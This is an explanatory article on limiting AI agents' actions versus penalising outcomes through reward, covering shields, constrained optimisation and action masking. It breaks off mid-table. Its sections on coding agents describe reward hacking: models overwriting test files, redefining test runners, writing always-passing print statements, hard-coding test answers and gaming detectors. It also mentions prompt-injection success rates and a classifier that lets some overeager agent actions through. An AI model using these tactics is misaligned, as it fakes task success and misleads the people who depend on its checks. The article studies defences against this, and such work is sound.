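# Limiting what an AI agent can do compared with penalising bad outcomes through reward

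## Actions, rewards and the two places to intervene

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings, picks an action, registers the result and picks again. Robot vacuum cleaners, game-playing programs and chatbots that run commands on a user's computer are all examples. Many agents learn through reinforcement learning, a training method in which the program tries actions, receives a number (the *reward*) and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward.

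Designers can try to prevent an agent from causing a particular harm in two basic ways. They can block the dangerous actions, so that the agent cannot take them whatever it has learned. Or they can leave every action available and penalise bad outcomes during training, so that the agent learns to prefer other actions. Either method can produce a robot vacuum cleaner that stays away from the stairs, but the two methods rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways.

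### The agent loop

The vacuum cleaner's *state* at any moment consists of its position in the flat, its battery charge and which patches of floor are still dirty. It can drive forward, turn left, turn right or return to its dock, and these options make up its *action space*. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each option a probability in each state. The software draws an action from those probabilities, and the vacuum moves to a new state, say 20 centimetres further on with one more patch clean. During training it then receives its reward, say 1 point per newly cleaned patch, and the loop starts again.

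Researchers write this loop down as a Markov decision process. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give the standard form, a tuple of five parts:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no further memory of how the agent got there. The last part, $\gamma$, is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

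$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The agent's objective is the sum of all its rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma$ for every step of delay, averaged over chance. The discount keeps the sum finite when the loop never ends, and it also favours earlier rewards. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Penalties shrink in the same way. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a penalty of 100 points that arrives 50 steps after the action that caused it counts for less than 8 points when the agent chooses that action.

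The same notation covers language models, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), which the model picks from a vocabulary of, for example, 128,000 tokens in Llama 3. The reward typically comes once, at the end, perhaps as a mark for a correct final answer. Developers usually set $\gamma$ to 1, since every response has an end. Unlike a vacuum on a slippery floor, a language model has perfectly predictable transitions, because the next state is just the old text with the chosen token added. But once another program executes the text as a command, the consequences depend on the computer it runs on and are no longer perfectly predictable.

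### Where each method acts

A *restriction* is any mechanism outside the reward that stops an action from being selected or carried out. A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from the reward when an undesired action or outcome is detected. It changes $R$ but not $\mathcal{A}$, so it affects which actions score well without removing any of them.

Langlois and Everitt write a simple restriction as a set $\mathcal{A}^{C}(s)$ of permitted actions in each state. The probability of an action then becomes

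$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)\,/\,Z(s,\pi) & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}^{C}(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z(s,\pi)$ is the total probability that the policy gave to the permitted actions. Suppose that at the top of the stairs the vacuum's policy puts 0.6 on driving forward, 0.3 on turning left and 0.1 on turning right. If the designers forbid driving forward there, the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. It makes no difference how strongly the policy favoured going forward.

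Now suppose the designers subtract 50 points for a fall instead. The vacuum can still drive forward. If the crumbs on the top step are worth 1 point, and going after them causes a fall once in a hundred tries, the expected penalty is only half a point, too small to deter the vacuum.

An intervention can enter the loop at three moments. The first is before the agent selects an action, when a checker can give it a list of admissible actions to choose from. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) call this a pre-shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. A *shield* is a checker that stands between the agent and the world and blocks or corrects unsafe actions. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a formal rule such as a grammar, also acts before selection.

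A post-shield acts between selection and execution. It lets the agent choose freely and corrects the choice only if it is unsafe. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of doing this. Replacement substitutes some safe action, such as braking, that need not resemble the original. Projection looks for the closest safe action, so a vacuum heading for the edge at full speed might slow to a crawl. Tool allowlists and sandboxes also act at this point. After a language model writes a command, the surrounding software either refuses to run it or runs it somewhere with nothing valuable in reach. Some shields only reweight risky actions, which makes them rarer without ruling them out, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes in its description of the field.

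A penalty comes after the outcome, or at least after the agent has produced something to judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), one language model periodically reviews another's training outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the existing reward seems to encourage. A judge then applies those penalties to every output. The model in training can still produce any of the offending text, and the penalties change only the reward it receives for doing so.

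Designers can use both methods on the same behaviour. To keep responses short, they can set a maximum length at which generation stops, and they can also reduce the reward for long answers. Yang and colleagues describe a training method, DAPO, that applies a penalty which grows as a response runs further past a threshold.

### Three strengths of assurance

Robotics researchers have useful terms for how strongly a method guarantees safety. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) starts from a function $c$ that is zero or negative whenever the machine is safe. For the vacuum, $c$ could be 5 centimetres minus the distance between its wheels and the edge of the top stair.

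- A **hard guarantee** requires $c \le 0$ at every step of every run.
- A **probabilistic guarantee** requires $\Pr(c \le 0) \ge p$ for some stated $p$ below 1.
- A **soft constraint** tolerates $c \le \epsilon$ and adds a penalty that vanishes only when $\epsilon$ is zero. Violations cost something, but nothing excludes them.

Brunke and colleagues also classify limits on the *expected* total of $c$ over a run as soft. A vacuum can meet such a limit, which applies only to the average, and still go down the stairs on a particular run. Real systems mix the levels. The limits on a robot's motors are typically hard, while the limits on where it may go can be soft.

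Probabilistic guarantees differ in what the probability covers. Brunke and colleagues' formula applies to each step separately. If a robot vacuum is safe with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is only about 37%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the agent to stay inside the safe set for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$.

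Stronger assurance of safety requires more knowledge of the world. Krasowski and colleagues note that soft constraints need no explicit model of the agent or its environment, since the agent learns about safety from experience. Probabilistic guarantees need a probabilistic model, which researchers may have to build from sampled data, and they still allow an occasional unsafe action. Hard guarantees need a model that covers everything in the real system that affects safety. This model can be much simpler than reality, provided it allows for every outcome that could really occur. A checker can then use it to verify actions one at a time, and a proof by induction extends safety from the single step to the whole run. The guarantee no longer applies if the real system behaves in a way the model doesn't allow for, such as when a floor is more slippery than the model assumes.

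In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, le Court et al. (2025) prove that their shield keeps an agent safe in training and at test time when the safety-relevant dynamics are known. "Safe" here refers to the probability of avoiding bad states, so a shielded agent could still reach one.

Text generation is the easy case for limiting actions, because the result of each action is predictable. Yang and colleagues note that constrained decoding guarantees well-formed output by construction, whereas a model with its full vocabulary depends entirely on the reward to learn valid output. The guarantee covers only form, so a well-formed command can still delete the wrong folder.

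Penalties generally give soft guarantees, and a restriction gives a hard one only if the checker that enforces it is reliable. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) restricts which commands may run. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post from May 2026, reports that the classifier stops roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute, so about one in six gets through. The 83% is a rate measured on observed behaviour, which is weaker than a probabilistic guarantee.

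In a small experiment, Pranger and Könighofer compared a penalty alone with a penalty plus a shield. Their agent crosses a grid with slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava, and on the slippery tiles it has a 0.1 probability of sliding off course. They trained it without a shield and with each of two shields, which blocked any action whose risk of eventually ending in lava exceeded 1% or 0.1%, and averaged five runs of each setup. The agent with only the penalty reached a reasonable score but fell into the lava throughout training. The shielded agents scored well early on and fell in only a few times.

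The result is valid, but the experiment's setup favoured shields. The grid is tiny, and the software automatically generated an exact model of it, which nobody can do for a kitchen. The penalty for falling was also no larger than the reward for reaching the goal, so a larger penalty might have reduced the number of falls. The experiment still shows that an agent can score well while having a small but steady number of accidents.

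### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Much of the literature on penalties is called reward shaping, a term with two meanings. In the loose sense, shaping is any term that designers add to the reward. Yang and colleagues use it this way for terms that encourage shorter responses, correct formatting or a particular style. In the strict sense, shaping covers only additions that leave the best policy unchanged. This sense goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that an added term has this property if it is the difference in some "potential" between one state and the next. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for these potential-based terms to avoid confusion.

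Murphy illustrates how loose reward shaping can go wrong with a soccer-playing agent that gets a small bonus for touching the ball. The agent may learn to touch the ball, back off and touch it again, because this earns more reward than trying to win. The designers meant the bonus as a hint, but it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) cautions that its reward terms, which were generated by a language model and some of which penalise stagnation, are not potential-based and so are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

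Strict shaping is usually unsuitable for safety because it leaves the best policy unchanged. If the highest-reward policy in the original task takes the vacuum over the crumbs on the top step, that policy is still the best one after strict shaping. A penalty meant to stop a high-reward behaviour has to change which policy is best. From here on, "reward shaping" has its loose sense unless the text specifies potential-based shaping.

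### Training time and deployment

During training, each time the agent incurs a penalty, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that the behaviour behind it becomes less likely. Developers usually then stop updating the network and release it, after which the agent receives no more penalties. The released network still gives low probability to the penalised actions in situations that resemble its training. Krasowski and colleagues cite evidence that agents struggle in unfamiliar states after deployment, even when the reward was correct. For example, a robot vacuum that learned to avoid stairs in simulated flats with wooden steps may not recognise glass ones.

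To learn from a penalty, an agent also has to incur it, or at least come close. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) contrasts a collision penalty, which discourages crashes, with a constraint on the distance to obstacles, which is meant to prevent every crash, even while the agent is still learning. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, but with a real robot, crashes during learning can cause damage or injury.

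A restriction works only where it is in force. If engineers block the vacuum from the stairs throughout training and then ship it without the block, it may never have learned to avoid stairs. Langlois and Everitt describe a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car from driving off the road during training but will not be there afterwards, so the car's policy should not come to rely on the supervisor's interventions.

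Anthropic's engineers make the same distinction for their own products. They write that training, system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, while the environment limits what it can reach. If passwords never enter the agent's sandbox, the agent cannot leak them from there, even if it tries. Measures that shape an agent's tendencies fail some of the time, and how often depends on how persistent the attacker is. On a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

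Since the two methods act at different times, designers can use both. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft reward terms during training and hard filters at execution. Designers can also combine the two during training. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues on a balancing pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, agents learned better when each intervention by the safety check also reduced their reward, plausibly because the penalty steered them away from actions the check would have overruled.

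## Penalising outcomes through reward

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed number of points whenever a detector reports a violation. Let $r$ be the original reward, and let the *cost* $c$ be 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't. The agent then trains on

$$r' = r - \lambda c$$

where the *penalty weight* $\lambda$ is the number of points that one violation costs. Designers have to build the detector and choose $\lambda$, and the two choices depend on each other. A detector that misses most violations needs a large $\lambda$ to make up for it, and a large $\lambda$ makes every false alarm expensive.

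### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It can work honestly, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and earns 1 point, or it can edit the tests so that they always pass, which earns 1 point for certain. Researchers call this kind of behaviour *reward hacking*: the agent collects the reward through a flaw in how the designers measure success, without doing the task they had in mind. A detector catches an edit with probability $q$ and wrongly flags an honest run with probability $f$. The expected rewards are

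$$\text{honest work: } 0.6 - \lambda f \qquad\qquad \text{editing the tests: } 1 - \lambda q$$

so honest work scores better when

$$\lambda > \frac{0.4}{q - f}$$

If the detector catches half of all edits and flags 2% of honest runs, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 0.83, which is less than the reward for success. If it catches only 5% of edits, $\lambda$ has to exceed 13.3. If it flags honest runs as often as edited ones, no penalty works.

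Harder tasks make this worse. If honest work succeeds only 20% of the time and the detector catches 5% of edits, the threshold rises to 26.7. At that weight, false alarms reduce the expected reward of an honest run to about −0.33. Doing nothing earns 0, so it becomes the agent's best choice.

With a success rate of $p$, honest work beats editing when $\lambda$ is above $(1-p)/(q-f)$, and it beats doing nothing when $\lambda$ is below $p/f$. Some value of $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions only if the false-alarm rate is lower than the detection rate multiplied by the success rate ($f < pq$). The table shows the two limits for a false-alarm rate of 2%.

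| Honest success rate | Edits caught | $\lambda$ must exceed | $\lambda$ must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.83 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 13.3 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 1.67 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 26.7 | 10 (no value works) |

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did a similar calculation for an actual training run in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming puzzles. The model earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests, but it could also hack the reward by redefining the function that ran the tests. They simulated a detector that gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of responses. A hack was then worth 0.8 points on average, because it earned 3.5 in the tenth of cases that the detector missed and 0.5 in the rest. A genuine attempt was worth about 1.25,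 given a success rate of roughly 35%.

The calculation treats $q$ as fixed, but a model trained against a real detector tends to learn the kinds of response that the detector misses, so $q$ falls. Simulated detectors with 90% and even 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real detectors that had scored the same or higher before training.

Without write access to the tests, the agent can't edit them, so honest work is its best option whether the success rate is 0.6 or 0.2. There is also no $\lambda$ to choose, and there are no false alarms. The post *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* calls this kind of fix "limiting affordances".

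Preventing an agent from editing tests also prevents it from doing some legitimate work. Programmers change tests when a specification changes, when a test is wrong, or when they rename a function that the tests call. They also add a new test for most bugs they fix. Designers can allow some of this work by letting the agent edit a working copy of the tests and using a protected original to calculate the reward, but then an agent that correctly repairs a faulty test gets no reward for the repair.

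Designers can express a restriction as an infinite penalty by treating a missing action as one with a reward of minus infinity, as Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) note in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*. They studied how to change a reward as little as possible while ensuring that every near-optimal policy avoids the forbidden actions. They proved that even approximating the smallest change is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The problem is easy when actions do not affect later states, because the designer can then treat each state separately.

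Designers who don't mind large changes can avoid this difficulty by putting an enormous penalty on each forbidden action. But that requires recognising forbidden actions reliably, and designers who can recognise one before it runs could block it instead. A penalty is more useful when the harm shows only in the outcome.

### Penalties that are too small or too large

When a robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, a low collision penalty can let it move recklessly, while a high one can discourage it from exploring.

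A large penalty can make a robot stop exploring before it has learned the task. Suppose an untrained robot arm moves almost at random, reaches the target once in 50 attempts for 1 point, and hits something once in 5. If it loses 1 point per collision, it averages −0.18 points per attempt by moving and 0 by keeping still. The arm may learn to keep still, even though a skilled arm would reach the target nearly every time. A penalty of 0.05 avoids this problem, but a trained arm would then collide whenever doing so raised its chance of reaching the target by more than 5 percentage points.

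The right penalty weight also differs considerably between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of eight fixed weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated environments. For each environment, the researchers identified the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty. This weight was 1 in DarkRoom, a simple navigation task, 10 for a car driving to a goal, and 30 for a simpler robot with the same kind of goal. Using a weight of 30 in DarkRoom would sacrifice much of the agent's performance.

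Wong and colleagues found the same two-sided problem in language models. They set the penalty at half, equal to or double the reward for a correct answer. Low-weight penalties did not reduce hacking. At double weight, with a penalty that grew with the detector's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. The researchers count this as gaming the detector, which differs slightly from the idleness in the worked example, but the resulting model is just as useless.

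Making the task easier reduced the share of runs that learned to hack, as the formula predicts. Without a detector, all runs learned to hack on a problem set where the model initially solved 20% of the problems, compared with 60% of runs on a set where it initially solved 49%.

False alarms also do harm, which the same three researchers measured in an earlier report, *Steering RL Training* (2025). A penalty based on a perfect detector brought hacking to about 0%, and the model learned to code at least as well as one trained without the loophole. Less accurate detectors could still suppress hacking, but the model coded less well. The training algorithm gives one score to a whole response, so a false alarm also discourages any good code in it.

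The report also explains why a penalty can be too small even when the detector catches most hacks. The algorithm reinforces responses that score above average. On hard problems, the average is low because most honest attempts fail, so a few undetected hacks can raise the average score for hacking above it. The researchers conclude that the expected reward for a hack should fall below the small formatting reward that most failed attempts receive.

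### Letting training adjust the weight

Instead of fixing $\lambda$, designers can state how much violation they will tolerate and let the training process find the weight. This is *constrained optimisation*:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the ceiling. The usual method is to train the agent on $r - \lambda c$ as before, but to update $\lambda$ along the way:

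$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the weight $\lambda$ changes. With a ceiling of 5%, a measured violation rate of 30% and a step size of 2, $\lambda$ rises by 0.5 at each update. When the rate drops to 3%, $\lambda$ falls by 0.04 per update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which one network estimates future reward, a second estimates future cost, and the policy learns from both.

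In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the adaptive weight, which they compare to a thermostat, to repair language models that have already learned to hack their reward. Their method reconstructs the reward that a model seems to have learned and splits it into a legitimate part and a hacking part. It then maximises the legitimate part while holding the hacking part under a ceiling, typically 10 to 20% of its original level. Unlike with a fixed weight, nobody has to tune $\lambda$ by hand, and the ceiling holds once training has converged.

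The constraint may not hold before convergence. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed that the weight $\lambda$ tends to overshoot and oscillate, so agents keep breaking the constraint during training. The standard update responds only to the accumulated excess. If violations have been high for a while, $\lambda$ keeps climbing until they drop below the ceiling, and then takes a long time to come down. Stooke and colleagues added terms that respond to the current excess and its rate of change, as in an industrial controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances to damp the oscillation, but has been tested only in simulation so far.

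*Saute RL* (2022) shows how bad individual runs can still be under a limit on the average, with figures for a simulated car that drives to a goal past hazards:

| Training method | Average safety cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 19.88 | 68.02 |
| Standard adaptive weight | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| Stooke and colleagues' controller | 13.72 | 83.00 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0.00 |

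The controller had a lower average cost than the standard method but higher costs in the tail of the distribution. Sauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state that the agent observes, nearly eliminated the cost and reduced the task reward by about 5%. These results come from one task and were measured during training, and the adaptive methods may do better elsewhere.

Constrained optimisation also doesn't improve the detector. In the coding example, suppose the designers set a ceiling of 5% and the detector catches 5% of edits. An agent that edits the tests on every run then has a measured edit rate of 5%, which satisfies the constraint.

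### Why potential-based terms cannot forbid anything

In potential-based shaping, the strict kind that leaves the best policy unchanged, the designer picks any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also has a converse: apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, any other change can make a worse policy come out on top unless the designer knows more about the environment.

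To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra terms over a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

Suppose the designers of the robot vacuum cleaner give the bottom of the stairs a potential of −50 and every other state a potential of 0, with $\gamma = 0.95$. A fall then changes the reward by $0.95 \times (-50) = -47.5$ points, but each later step at the bottom adds $0.95 \times (-50) + 50 = 2.5$ points. Discounted back to the moment of the fall, these gains add up to 47.5 points and cancel the penalty.

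These terms are still useful alongside a real penalty. For the robot arm that learned to keep still, designers could add a potential that rises as the arm nears the target. The arm would then get some reward for early progress, without changing the trade-off the designers had set between collisions and success.

### Penalising every change that is not on a list

All the penalties described so far require designers to know in advance which outcomes are bad. A robot pushing a box across a room might knock over a vase on the way, and nobody can list everything it could break. In *Worrying about the Vase* (June 2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed listing the acceptable changes instead and penalising all others.

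The agent in this proposal divides the world into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one is. Suppose that after an action, 0.9 of the probability for one object moves from "vase" to "shards". If the change from vase to shards is not on a list of allowed changes, the agent receives a penalty proportional to that 0.9. Each change on the list has a direction, so the list can allow repairs without allowing breakages. The agent can learn the list from recordings of acceptable changes. The method, which TurnTrout calls *whitelisting*, penalises changes rather than restricting what the agent can do, so the agent can still break the vase if the reward for doing so is large enough.

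TurnTrout tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where agents earned reward only for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with the whitelist completed every level without breaking any. The grid worlds had a fixed set of object types that the agent could already recognise, though, and most of TurnTrout's own doubts concern what happens without that help:

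- The agent may try to prevent changes that other people cause, since those also count against it. TurnTrout calls this clinginess, and considers it a gaping hole in impact penalties generally.
- The easiest way to avoid penalties may be to lock objects away in some protected state.
- The method discounts small shifts in probability as sensor noise, so an agent could bring about a forbidden change slowly enough to escape the penalty.
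- Some damage leaves an object's type unchanged. A hard drive that a magnet has wiped is still a hard drive.
- The agent may come to divide the world differently. If it starts to treat a tiled floor as many separate tiles, removing one may no longer count as breaking the floor.

The main attraction of the method is that an incomplete list should in principle make the agent too cautious rather than dangerous. This is true only if the object types capture the harms that matter. TurnTrout expected the approach to help with short- and medium-term systems but doubted that it would work in much more capable ones.

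### Penalties written during training

Another way to deal with unforeseen behaviour is to wait until it appears and then penalise it. This is the idea of Dynalize, the method of Baldo and colleagues in which one language model writes penalties for another. The main reward comes from a *reward model*, a network that has learned from human comparisons to score how good a response is. The full reward is

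$$r' = r_{\text{model}} - \lambda n$$

where $r_{\text{model}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of penalties currently in force that the response triggers. Baldo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores and looks for bad habits that training is reinforcing. It can add at most one penalty at a time to a list, and only for a habit it finds in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new response against the current list. A penalty leaves the list when no response in a step triggers it.

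The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. They measured quality with outside benchmarks that played no part in the reward. When they trained with the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark results peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize raised the final benchmark scores from 3.37 to 3.80 for counselling and from 54.8 to 60.5 for writing. It also beat the best intermediate version of the model trained without penalties, so stopping that training early would not have done as well.

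One weakness of the counselling result is that the same model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark. This overlap probably doesn't explain the gap, which was slightly larger when Kimi-K3 did the grading instead (3.54 against 4.06).

The penalties reduced the bad habits, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training. Dynalize also can't act on a habit until it has appeared in several responses, which is tolerable for verbal tics but not for an action that does serious damage the first time.

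Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model. They retrained it on the original 30,000 or so training pairs plus about 15,000 new ones that targeted the discovered habits. The policy hacked the new reward model too, mostly with different habits.

### Coding agents that can change their own tests

Two testbeds from 2026 implement the worked example. In both, a language model can either solve a problem or tamper with the code that checks its solution.

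*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one for the solution and one with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the answer is correct, so they can count hacks exactly.

Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to hack. The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those solutions happened to contain hacks. Most of the larger models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked in 96% of its final answers.

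They tested several remedies on that model. Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points for each hack brought the hacking rate below 20%. Larger penalties worked better, and the model's real success rate kept improving. The effect carried over to other programming problems, and on the HumanEval benchmark the hacking rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 as the penalty increased. Instructions in the prompt not to touch the tests suppressed hacking faster but damaged real performance, and the stricter version reduced it to zero. Deleting the hacks from the example solutions beforehand worked best, keeping hacking near zero with a success rate of about 0.78.

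Conditions for the penalty were close to ideal because every hack in this environment involves an improper change to one of two files, which a simple file comparison can catch. With $q = 1$ and $f = 0$, the break-even weight equals the honest failure rate. For a model that solves 78% of the puzzles, that rate is 0.22, and even the smallest penalty exceeds it.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) compares penalties and restrictions more directly. Wu and Tang trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems, with and without write access to the function that runs the tests. With access, both models went through the same three phases. For about 10 steps they tried to rewrite the tests but failed, because their own code couldn't pass the new tests. They then went back to solving problems for about 15 steps. Since they rarely succeeded, they returned to rewriting the tests,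 this time using print statements that could never fail. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards learning, the models returned to rewriting the tests sooner, which supports the view that they do so because they earn too little reward from honest solutions.

Wu and Tang then tried several penalties. In one, a language model judged whether each response was a hack. In another, they measured how strongly the model's internal activations resembled a pattern associated with taking shortcuts, and scaled down the reward for responses where the resemblance was above average. The table gives the hacking rate when the trained model has write access, and the share of problems it solves when it doesn't.

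| Training setup | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Write access, judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Write access, shortcut penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The restriction did better than every penalty on both measures. The models trained without write access rarely hacked even after they were given it, presumably because hacking had never earned them reward. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler than their method. They left the loophole open to study hacking.

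The size of the shortcut penalty mattered, as the break-even calculation suggests. The penalty multiplies the reward by $1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the shortcut score and $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0.5 and 1 for above-average scores. Phi-4-mini hacked 84% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, when a flagged hack still earns a positive reward, and 24.9% of the time with $\alpha = 2$, when the reward becomes negative.

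Write protection stops only the hacks that modify protected files, and *Countdown-Code* reports two kinds that don't. Qwen2.5-7B almost always hacked by overwriting the test file, which making that file read-only would have prevented. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B instead changed the target number in the solution file to one it could reach. To stop this, the checker would need its own protected copy of the puzzle. On HumanEval, models trained in the puzzle environment sometimes wrote programs that recognised the visible test inputs and returned the expected answers. File permissions can't prevent that, because the cheating is in the file the agent is supposed to write.

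## Masking actions in discrete choices

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so designers don't have to set a penalty weight. Masks are simplest for *discrete* choices, in which the agent picks one option from a finite list. Constrained decoding, for example, masks tokens from a finite vocabulary. A continuous action, such as a steering angle, isn't chosen from a finite list, so methods like the one in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) restrict the range of values instead.

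Game-playing agents often need masks because most of their actions are impossible at a given moment. The action space for the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 actions, including purchases that the player can't afford. A policy network has a fixed number of outputs, so it scores every action in every state, including the impossible ones.

### How a mask changes the probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one score per action, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the scores $l_i$ into probabilities:

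$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Before the softmax converts scores into probabilities, the mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −100 million. The exponential of that number is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The other actions share all the probability, in the same proportions as they would without the mask.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all have a score of 1. The agent picks $a_0$ and receives a return of 1, and training then changes each score in proportion to its gradient. The gradient is 1 minus the action's probability for $a_0$, and the negative of the action's probability for each of the other three.

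| | $a_0$ (chosen) | $a_1$ | $a_2$ (forbidden) | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the gradient for $a_2$ is zero, so training doesn't change its score in this state.

Huang and Ontañón conclude that the masked policy is an ordinary policy and that the update is its correct gradient, even though an outside program overwrites scores. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies the update, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's weights. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. Training therefore improves the agent's behaviour with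 the mask on, but the proof does not cover its behaviour without the mask.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a minimal real-time strategy game. The agent earns 1 point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker returns it to base. A game lasts at most 200 steps, and the researchers counted the task as solved at 40 points. Each action combines eight choices, including which unit to command and which to attack. The agent selects a unit by picking a square on the map, and most squares are empty.

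The agents trained for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, with four random seeds for each setup. One group had a mask that allowed only valid squares for the two unit choices. These agents could still make other invalid choices, such as giving a unit the wrong parameters for its action. The other groups had no mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The table shows the average return at the end of training.

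| Method | 4×4 map | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
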